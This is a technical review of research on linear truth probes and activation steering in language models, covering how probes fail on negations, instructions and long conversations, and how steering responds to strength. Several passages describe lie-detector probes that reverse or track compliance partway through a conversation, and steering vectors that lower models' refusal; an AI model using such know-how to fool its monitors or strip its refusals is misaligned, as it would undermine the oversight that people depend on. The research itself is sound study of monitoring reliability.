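In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On the negations of those statements, the probes had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and transferred well only in the middle layers. Tests on affirmative statements alone would have given no reason to choose layer 20 over layer 5.

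They also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of it and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one.

We can put these shares into the formula in place of |u|² and |g|². At layer 7, the gap between true and false scores on negations should be (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58 times the gap on affirmative statements. If the AUROC on affirmative statements is 0.999 and the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, the predicted AUROC on negations is about 0.04, close to the measured value near 0. At layer 12 the shares are equal, so the formula predicts chance performance. In later layers the general direction has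 the larger share, so the formula predicts successful transfer. The agreement is only rough, and the formula leaves out the truth-related variation outside these two shares, which is about half of the total at layer 7 and a third at layer 12.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, which Bürger's team measured partway through. This narrows the earlier measurement to the layers where both components are large, without refuting it. It also reveals a problem with how researchers choose layers. Bürger's team chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to their spread, across several datasets. In the formula, separation within one kind of statement depends on |g|² + |u|², while transfer to the other kind depends on |g|² − |u|², so the layer with the best separation may transfer poorly.

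### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Negating a statement does not change the underlying fact. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take more steps to check. They used nine tasks and labelled each statement as correct or incorrect.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
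| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Two counts over six cities | The same, with a count for each of two countries. |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The six city tasks draw on the same kind of knowledge, so missing facts are unlikely to explain a probe's failure to transfer between them. When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same task, the first four tasks became almost perfectly readable in the early to middle layers. The two longer counting tasks and the arithmetic became readable only later, if at all.

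At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts transferred to negations, pairs of facts and two-city counts, but did much worse on longer lists. Even a probe trained on two-city counts, a harder task, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city counts, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city counts. Its improvement over chance (0.50) was about a fifth as large. The layer therefore contains a linear signal for whether a five-city count is right, but mostly along a different direction from the one the two-city probe learned.

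Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list to find where the difficulty starts. Probes trained and tested on lists of the same length did much worse with three cities than with two, but going to four or five made little further difference. With two cities, the model can check each one separately, as it would for a pair of facts, and may not need to count. The probe may therefore have failed to transfer because the model judges the two kinds of statement in different ways. But longer lists also make longer sentences, and the researchers can't rule out that surface features such as sentence length contribute.

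The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three, but in one version of the test, even a probe trained on three operations scored only 0.59 on new examples of the same kind. When training on the target task itself gives such a low score, failure to transfer to that task is little evidence about whether the tasks share a direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) instead looks for limits on transfer between statements that are true empirically, logically or within a fiction.

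A few words of instruction can also change the direction a truth probe finds. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes at the final token. For facts, negations and pairs of facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements were less accurate on the versions with instructions, and much less accurate at some layers for single facts and their negations. Instructions with different wording gave similar directions.

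The instruction improved transfer between some tasks. The probe trained on one operation averaged 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks without the instruction and 1.0 with it. The probe trained on two operations generalised poorly without it and averaged 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, the instruction mainly helped probes trained on counting. But the difficulty with long lists appeared in all four models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and with every wording.

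Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference to the directions, so the punctuation mark didn't cause the shift. Replacing the instruction with a nonsense sentence, still followed by "Answer:", also moved the direction, though less, and didn't improve transfer. Keeping the question but removing the word "Answer" left the direction close to the one for bare statements, so the question alone doesn't explain the shift. At "Answer:" the model is about to reply, and a probe there may detect its preparation for a "yes" or "no" along with the truth of the statement.

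### Training on several datasets

If each dataset has its own correlate of truth, training on several should weaken the correlates and leave whatever the datasets share. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Manifold*, using questions and answers instead of statements. They first trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across 11 models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on new questions from the same set.

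They then tested the probes on three other datasets: SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify). The second column below gives the average score of probes trained only on TruthfulQA. For the third column, they trained on three datasets at a time and tested on one they had left out.

| Model | TruthfulQA only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 |
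| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Because each test dataset was new to the probe, the gains for the larger models are good evidence that the datasets share part of their signal. The GPT-2 models hardly improved. They are the smallest in the table and the only ones without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), so Cho and colleagues can't tell whether size or instruction tuning matters.

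A fifth dataset, HaluEval, gave a clearer reversal. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The two directions were almost perpendicular (absolute cosine 0.08), and Cho and colleagues attribute the low scores to this mismatch. But perpendicular directions alone would usually give a score near 0.5. A score of 0.18 suggests that the TruthfulQA probe also picks up something whose relation to truth reverses on HaluEval, much as u's does on negations.

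Cho and colleagues also steered Qwen2-7B along its correctness direction. The share of wrong answers on TruthfulQA questions fell steadily from 0.61 at the most negative steering strength to 0.52 at the most positive, while random directions had almost no effect. Cho and colleagues didn't test whether a direction from one dataset steers answers on another. They also didn't test negation, so the jointly trained probes could still contain a polarity-sensitive part.

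### When a conversation reverses the score

So far the contexts have been separate datasets. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same and changed what came before them. They gave Gemma 3 27B each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. The datasets were balanced between the two answers, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising "Yes".

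To summarise the result, they used a *margin score*. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

summed over the questions. A question adds 3 to the margin if the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1, and subtracts 3 if the scores are the other way round. A shifted threshold has no effect on the margin.

In the first context, "opposite day", the user told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, then gave two examples. Without this prompt, the probe had separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly. After the instruction, the margin between them shrank, and after the examples it turned negative. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these probes detected the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual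 one. They therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by fact, to the training data, and the resulting probe gave consistent results with and without the prompt.

They applied this sturdier probe during two longer conversations. In one, a user discussed consciousness with the model. In the other, the model began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Other models or people had written these conversations, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if it had taken part. The margin stayed roughly constant on general science questions. On questions about the conversation's topic it turned negative, meaning the probe scored the non-factual answers higher than the factual ones.

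The model's own answers changed in a similar way. These are the percentages it answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The consciousness labels are disputable because the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on a contested theory. The chakra questions mostly avoid this problem, and the reversal occurred there too.

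Several variations help identify the cause. When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the result was much the same. The margin changed far less when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and one about a language model becoming conscious had somewhat more, so fictional content alone was not enough to reverse the scores. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. After the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin partly back.

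The reversal was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and barely appeared in the 4B version. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so there was no baseline for the longer test. The evidence for reversal in ordinary conversation therefore comes from a few conversations and one family of models.

### Did the direction move?

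A negative margin has at least two possible explanations. The model's direction for factuality may have changed, so that the old probe now points the wrong way. Or the direction may have stayed the same, while the probe partly tracked something else, such as whether an answer suits the role the model is playing.

If the direction had simply moved, the probe should have failed on every question asked at that point in the conversation. It still worked on general science. The first explanation therefore needs the direction to move for some topics and not for others at the same moment. The second accounts for this more easily, and we can write it in the same form as the effect of negation. Let t be +1 for a factual answer and −1 for a non-factual one. Let c be +1 if the factual answer to the question suits the current role, and −1 if the non-factual one does. Then

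h = t·g + t·c·u

and t·c is +1 exactly when the answer fits the role. Without a conversation, the model plays a factual assistant, c is always +1, and the probe learns g + u. After the chakra conversation, c is −1 for questions about chakras but still +1 for questions about sound in a vacuum. If u is longer than g, the probe reverses on the first and works on the second.

This account doesn't easily explain why the sturdier probe still reversed. On opposite day c is also −1, so training on opposite-day examples should have removed u from the probe. Answering in reverse on instruction may affect the activations differently from playing a character, in which case the training removed only the first effect.

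von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came close to testing this directly. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then placed both the true answer and the character's false answer after the same description of the character. A probe that detects only the character would score 0.5 on this test, and one that detects whether the answer suits the character would score below it.

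In Llama 3.3 70B, earlier probes scored between 0.33 and 0.90. To find out what else these probes detected, von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which truth conflicted with other features. In one test, the prompt demanded an answer in square brackets, and the probe was used to pick between the correct sum in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones. A probe trained on affirmative and negated statements, following Marks and Tegmark and Bürger's team, scored 0.105. Balancing the two kinds of statement had not stopped it from favouring answers that follow instructions. In another test, a character privately believed that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt left the model free to disagree. Several probes scored close to 1 on this test but failed the bracket test, so they were tracking compliance more than the character's belief.

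von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on the same kinds of statement plus questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. They labelled the answers by fact, so obeying the prompt no longer went with being correct. This probe scored 0.976 on the characters in Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.90 in both Gemma models. Its perfect score on the bracket test is less informative, because they had designed the training data to remove that confound.

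For characters set up in a single prompt, these models have a direction that separates true from false, and a probe can find it if the training data keep truth apart from compliance. This favours the explanation that earlier probes tracked a correlate of truth, but it doesn't settle what happened in the longer conversations, which von Klinski and colleagues didn't study. Lampinen and colleagues had also trained against reversed answers and still saw a reversal, although they used a single opposite-day prompt and read the activation at "Yes" or "No" instead of at the end of the turn. Running the newer probe on the chakra conversation would be a useful next test. Other correlates may also remain, since one earlier probe in Gemma 4 31B was almost perfect on all three confound tests but scored 0.171 on the characters.

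Someone monitoring a model mainly needs to know whether the probe can be fixed. Better training data can fix it if it learned a correlate of truth, but no fixed probe will work if the direction really changes with the topic and the turn. Under either explanation, the score is wrong until the problem is solved, and it may become wrong partway through a conversation.

A conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, where it best predicted whether the model would say "Yes" or "No". Steering along this direction made the model more likely to say "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to say "No" after the chakra conversation. For questions about consciousness, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation.

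This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Even if the direction always represents the claim in the question being true, steering towards "true" would make a model answer "No" when it is playing a character who denies true claims. The direction also came from a different token position than the factuality probe's, so steering along it doesn't test whether the model uses the information that probe reads.

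## How steering along a direction tests linearity

Steering can show that a model uses the direction a truth probe reads, which the probe can't show by itself even if it works in every conversation. By varying the steering strength, researchers can also test whether the output changes in proportion to it.

### The intervention

Researchers usually write the steered activation as h + αv, where v is a vector of any length along the direction and α is a number they vary. If v has length one, α is the steering strength m from the first section.

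Researchers usually add v to the residual stream at a single layer, but they choose different token positions. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, add it at every position of the prompt. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, add it only at the last position, where they also read the answer. Adding v at every position lets it affect the output through more paths, because the last token also attends to the steered activations of earlier tokens.

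The meaning of α depends on the length of v. If v is the unscaled mean difference, then α = 1 moves the mean activation of examples without the concept to the mean of examples with it. If v is a unit vector, α has no such reference point. Activations differ in length between layers and models, so α = 2 may be a large push in one layer or model and a negligible one in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore multiplies the push by the length of the activation being steered. Yu and colleagues instead express the length of the push as a fraction, ρ, of the layer's average activation length, which they measured on 10,000 web documents.

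For a test of linearity, it is safer to set the steering vector's length from the layer average. If the length depends on the individual activation, it can differ between two inputs, and a difference in their responses may reflect only the difference in length.

The result also depends on how the output is measured. Some researchers record the log-odds between two possible answers. Others average a model's ratings on a questionnaire, or ask a second language model to judge whether each generated text shows the concept. A linear effect gives a straight line in log-odds, but generally not on the other two scales.

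### What a linear direction predicts

Let y(h) be the log-odds of an answer that expresses the concept. If the rest of the model uses the concept linearly, then

y(h + αv) = y(h) + kα

where the slope k is the same for every starting activation h. This leads to five predictions.

1. **A steady response.** Equal increases in α change the log-odds by equal amounts, at least over the range of positions along v that real inputs occupy.
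2. **The same slope from different starting points.** Inputs may start with different log-odds, but the same push changes them by the same amount.
3. **Additive effects.** Adding two vectors together changes the log-odds by the sum of their separate effects.
4. **Little change elsewhere.** Outputs unrelated to the concept stay roughly as they were.
5. **More effect than a random vector.** A random vector of equal length is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so it should have a slope near zero.

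Testing additivity takes four runs: one without steering, one with each vector alone, and one with both. If w is the second vector and β its multiplier, the prediction is that

y(h + αv + βw) − y(h + αv) − y(h + βw) + y(h) = 0.

Bigelow and colleagues found that steering and examples in the prompt have additive effects on the log-odds. Their experiment resembles this test, with examples in place of the second vector.

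The comparison with random vectors matters because any large enough change to the activations can disturb a model. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models towards or away from refusing requests and tested at least five random vectors of equal length in each case. Subtracting the random vectors' effect changed the sign, significance or status of the result in three of eight cases.

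### Straight lines that any direction would give

A straight response curve is weak evidence when the pushes are small. For any smooth function y, a Taylor expansion gives

y(h + αv) = y(h) + α(∇y·v) + ½α²(vᵀHv) + …

Here ∇y is the gradient, which describes how fast y changes with each entry of h, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with h. When α is small, the α² term is negligible, so y changes linearly with α whatever the model computes.

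The circle from the first section shows how small pushes can make a curved response look straight. Suppose the rest of the model uses the angle, and we start at the point (1, 0). Pushing up by 0.1 and 0.2 gives angles of 5.71° and 11.31°, close to the 5.73° and 11.46° that an exactly straight response would give. The curve becomes clear with a push of 1, which gives 45° instead of 57.3°.

Small pushes along random vectors also produce straight lines, so straightness at that scale doesn't distinguish v from a random vector. The slope is more informative, and can be compared with the slope for random vectors. It can also be compared between inputs, because the gradient may differ between activations even if each response is straight. To test proportionality, the pushes need to cover at least the distance between examples with the concept and examples without it.

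Just before the output matrix, even large pushes can give straight lines. As in the first section, the log-odds there are a linear function of the activation, apart from a normalisation step that roughly divides it by its length. If we hold the divisor fixed at s, the log-odds of token a over token b are

(γ(a) − γ(b))·(h + αv)/s.

This is a straight line in α for every v, even a random one, whether the concept is arranged along a line, a circle or anything else. The slope doesn't depend on h, and the effects of two vectors add. The first three predictions therefore hold by arithmetic at this point in the model, so confirming them there provides no evidence about the concept's geometry.

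The same problem affects earlier layers to a lesser degree. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the vector αv reaches the end of the model along with any changes it causes on the way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final activation, before normalisation, as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the later layers' response. When few layers remain, a straight line may mostly reflect the direct path from v to the output matrix. The researcher can calculate the slope this path would produce from v and the token vectors, and compare it with the measured slope.

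### Bent curves from a linear effect

A bend in the response to steering does not prove that the concept is curved. Suppose steering has a linear effect on the log-odds, which equal −1 + 0.5α.

| α | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.95 |

Going from 0 to 2 raises the probability by 0.23, but going from 4 to 8, twice as far, raises it by only 0.22. The curve flattens because a probability can't exceed 1.

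With more than two possible answers, a probability can rise and then fall as α increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified language model in which the logits (the scores that determine each token's probability) are a matrix times the activation, and v is a mean difference. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

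Take three tokens with M equal to 0, 1 and 2, and initial probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Token | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| M = 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| M = 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The middle token's probability rises at first because steering favours it over the most common token, then falls as the probability of the token that steering favours most grows. The log-odds between any two of these tokens still change linearly with steering strength. If the concept consists of the last two tokens, their combined probability rises from 0.10 to 0.97 along an S-shaped curve.

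Taimeskhanov and colleagues then steered 11 real models towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil and medicine. The probabilities of most of the concept-related tokens they tracked rose and fell in this way. The share of generated texts that a judge model assigned to the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation marks became the most probable tokens. These results are compatible with a linear effect on log-odds, but many nonlinear effects would also produce curves that level off at 0 and 1.

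Normalisation also makes the effect of steering nonlinear. Suppose the activation has length 1 and is perpendicular to a unit vector v. After adding αv and dividing by the new length, the component along v is α/√(1 + α²). At α = 0.2 this is 0.196, about 2 per cent below the linear value of 0.2, but at α = 1 it is 0.71, and it can never exceed 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the output of a standard transformer comes to depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. Later layers can also make the effect nonlinear, for example if their output barely changes at small α but changes sharply at larger α.

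Finally, steering may make the text incoherent. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, famous people and styles of punctuation. They added the mean difference at layer 15, multiplied by coefficients from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. The scores for the target behaviour generally rose, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. A model that no longer writes sensible sentences can't express a trait well, so the fall doesn't show that the trait is curved. If the vectors were unscaled, even the smallest coefficient covered the whole average gap between the two kinds of example, so the results are mostly evidence about activations that the model doesn't normally produce.

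### Linear fits for moral concepts

Yu and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence for a steady response. They tested 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five moral concerns from a theory in psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged the activations for about 200 one-sentence scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios about ordinary social norms. They then steered the models along the resulting direction during a moral questionnaire and recorded the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability of each.

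The study used seven steering strengths, with ρ from −0.20 to 0.20. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, a straight line accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation in the ratings (R² ≥ 0.90). Positive steering strengthened the concern and negative steering weakened it.

The figure of 68 out of 70 is weaker support for linearity than it sounds. Yu and colleagues steered at every layer and selected the one with the steepest slope among those with an R² of at least 0.90. In each of the 68 cases, therefore, at least one layer passed the test. We can't infer from this how often a layer chosen for some other reason would pass.

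An R² of 0.90 is also compatible with a large bend. If the change in the rating were ρ + 2.5ρ², the strongest positive push would raise the rating by 0.30 and the strongest negative one would lower it by only 0.10, but an ordinary straight-line fit to the seven points would still have an R² of 0.90. The actual fits for care, fairness and sanctity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were better, with an R² above 0.97.

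The pushes were also small, at most a fifth of the length of a typical activation. At the reported slope of 1.42, the largest push changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rating by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A smooth model might respond almost linearly to such a small push whether or not its moral concepts were linear. Yu and colleagues had good reason to stay in this range, since larger pushes damaged some models. In the 11 models they checked, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points for pushes up to ρ = 0.20 in either direction, and by up to 5.2 points at 0.40.

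Their evidence that the directions affect moral answers is better than their evidence about shape. They also steered along the difference between care and authority while giving the models a separate questionnaire about personal values. Psychological theory predicts that values such as benevolence will rise and values such as tradition will fall. The change had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases, but these cases overlap because some scores are averages of others. Answers to a single question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

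### The same vector in chat and in agents

Researchers can test different starting points by applying the same vector in more than one context. Pinto did this for refusal in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model follows a set format, calls dummy tools and reads their results. Pinto varied the steering strength in both settings, with about 200 requests per case, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of responses that showed the target behaviour.

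Earlier work summarised such comparisons by a single ratio, the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. That ratio describes the model only if the two curves are proportional, because otherwise it also depends on the steering strength at which it is measured. The table gives the strength at which each fitted curve reaches its midpoint and the range of the ratio across strengths. Pinto did not include Gemma in the analysis of ratios.

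| Model and target | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent setting | Ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |

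In all five cases with a ratio, the vector had a larger effect in the agent setting at some steering strengths and a smaller effect at others. The change in the ratio was statistically clear in four of them, so we can reject the hypothesis that the curves are proportional.

If the ratio of the changes in probability between two settings varies with steering strength, that doesn't by itself rule out a linear effect on log-odds. Suppose the log-odds at strength α are −1 + 0.5α in chat and −2 + 0.5α in the agent setting, so only the starting point differs. At strengths of 2, 4 and 8, the change in probability in the agent setting is 0.65, 0.82 and 1.11 times the change in chat. The ratio goes from below 1 to above 1 even though the vector has the same effect on the log-odds in both settings.

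This explanation also predicts that the two curves have the same shape and differ only by a sideways shift. Pinto found that a sideways shift fitted better than a change in height in all five cases, or in four when the highest strengths were left out. But in three of the five, the size of the shift depended on whether it was measured low or high on the curve. So either the slope differed between the settings or the response wasn't linear in log-odds.

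In a more direct test, Pinto measured how far the unsteered activations already pointed along v in each setting, and how long they were. If the vector worked the same way in both settings, these two quantities should predict the change in the midpoint. The prediction failed in three of five cases. For Llama, it implied that the agent setting would need about 40 per cent less steering, when that setting needed 21 per cent more. One weakness is that Pinto measured the starting position along v only at the last token of the prompt but steered at every token.

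The Llama result is also fragile, because its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high steering strengths. Pinto is the sole author and states that an automated AI system ran the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Inputs that respond in reverse

An average over many inputs can hide differences between them. If three quarters of inputs have a slope of 1.5 and the rest have a slope of −0.5, the average is a straight line with a slope of 1. This looks like a perfect result, even though steering has the opposite of its intended effect on a quarter of them.

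Tan and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions about the model's behaviour, adding between −1.5 and 1.5 times the mean difference at the last token. For each question, they measured the logit difference between the answer that matched the behaviour and the one that didn't, and fitted a line whose slope is an estimate of k.

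The slopes varied widely between questions. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering, and on a substantial share of individual questions steering had the opposite of its intended effect. Saturation can't explain this, because a logit difference has no upper limit and saturation flattens a curve without reversing its slope. These reversals are therefore stronger evidence against a common slope than any bend in a probability curve.

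Part of the cause was a preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No". Suppose v raises the log-odds of the matching answer by 1 per unit of α, but also raises the log-odds of "A" over "B" by 1.5. The slope is then 2.5 when the matching answer is "A" and −0.5 when it is "B". If "B" is the matching answer on half the questions, that half responds in reverse, even though both effects are linear. Similarly, a truth probe reverses on negated statements when it has learned a polarity-sensitive direction along with the general one.

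Balancing the letters in the training examples should cancel such a preference out of the mean difference. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that reviews this work, notes that the preference appeared even with balanced data, so an imbalance of letters can't be the whole explanation.

The thesis also describes the vectors as consistently weaker when Tan's team changed the instructions around the questions. Pinto disputes this, reporting that some slopes were higher under the changed instructions and others were lower, and that the original and new slopes were correlated at 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. A behaviour that steered well under one set of instructions thus tended to steer well under another, even though results for individual questions differed.

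### The cylindrical account

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for the variation that keeps the idea that concepts are directions. It starts from the fact that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and changing one concept disturbs others.

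Gao and colleagues define an input's *central axis* as the line from its current activation to one that would produce a fluent answer expressing the concept. A steering vector averaged over other inputs will point partly along this axis and partly sideways. They summarise the sideways part by its position in a plane perpendicular to the axis. In some sectors of this plane, the sideways part helps bring out the concept, while in others it strengthens competing concepts and delays or suppresses the intended one. The hypothesis is named after the axis and the plane around it.

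According to the theory, the favourable sectors can't be identified from the axis, because when there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same displacement. In two dimensions, for example, the displacement (1, 1) could be one step along each of two perpendicular concepts, or a single longer step along a third concept that lies between them. The same steering vector might help in one case and hinder in the other.

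In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (2026), Gao and colleagues looked for this structure by searching for vectors that made a chosen text more probable for a single input. They used the main direction among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane. The favourable and unfavourable sectors of the plane stayed in roughly the same places at different points along the axis. In one example, a user wants help with a crossword while the vector pushes the model towards C++ syntax. Moderate steering in one sector produced a lesson on data types, while in another the model still made a general offer of help. The dominant axis is partly a product of the method, because every search began at a multiple of the same difference vector.

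They also tested 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the concept appeared later and the text broke down later, as the theory predicts. But shrinking that part also shortens the whole vector, which would probably delay both anyway.

Gao and colleagues also compared pairs of inputs. If the axis determined how an input responds, inputs with similar axes should start to show the concept at similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, which is essentially no relationship. This fits their claim that the favourable sectors are unpredictable, but a noisy measurement of when the concept appears would give the same result.

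The steering strength α at which a concept appears is a poor measure of whether inputs share a slope, because it also depends on where each input starts. If the log-odds of the concept rise by 0.5 per unit of α, an input that starts at −1 reaches even odds at α = 2 and one that starts at −3 reaches them at α = 6, even though both responses are linear with the same slope. Fitting a separate line to the log-odds of each input, as Tan's team did, distinguishes a different starting point from a different slope.

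Researchers have had mixed results predicting from the training activations which concepts will steer well. According to Gao and colleagues, Braun and others (2025) used the separation between positive and negative examples to do this. Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). Their paper is unclear about whether they measured separation in the activations or in the scores for the target behaviour, so the two results may not conflict.

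Overlap between concept directions is not enough to explain why inputs respond differently to the same steering vector. If the log-odds were a linear function of the activation, with weights w, then adding αv would change them by α(w·v) for every input, however much v overlapped with other concepts. If adding the same vector raises the log-odds for one input and lowers them for another, the model's later computation must treat the two starting activations differently. Under the cylindrical hypothesis, concepts are therefore still fixed directions, but adding the same vector can have different effects from different starting activations.

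## Steering that works through states the model does not normally produce

Suppose steering with a vector v raises the log-odds steadily and by the same amount from different starting points, while random vectors have no effect. This would show that v controls the output, but not that the model represents the concept along v. The steered activation may lie outside the *natural distribution*, the set of activations the model produces on real inputs without intervention. The model still computes an output from such an activation, but it may do so through a computation that it does not normally use for the concept.

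### How interventions leave the natural distribution

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a disc to show how easily an intervention can produce a state the model does not normally produce. Suppose the activations for some concept fill a disc of radius r around the origin. In *activation patching*, a researcher copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. If we take the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so about 0.41r outside the disc. Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the two values never occur together. Adding the vector (r, 0) to the activation (0, r) would give the same point.

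Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates can produce points outside any convex shape, not just the disc, unless the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

They also measured how far three common methods move the activations of real models:

- adding a mean difference, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct;
- replacing activations in the same model with their reconstructions by a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary;
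- *distributed alignment search* (DAS) in a 7-billion-parameter model, which uses gradient descent to find directions along which swapping values between runs changes the output as intended.

For each method, Grant and colleagues computed the earth mover's distance between the altered activations and natural ones. This is the average distance between paired points from the two sets, using the pairing that makes the total distance smallest. Their baseline was the same distance between two sets of natural activations. The distance was above the baseline for all three methods, including the mean difference, which changes behaviour accurately. Some departures from the natural distribution do no harm, so they don't conclude that the methods are invalid.

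### Harmless departures and hidden pathways

Steering an activation into a state the model does not normally produce is harmless if the change does not affect later computation. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wu = 0 for some vector u, then W(h + u) = Wh, so adding u has no effect. Similarly, if later computation depends only on whether a coordinate is positive, changing that coordinate from 5 to 1 does not affect the output, even if the resulting combination of coordinates never occurs on real inputs.

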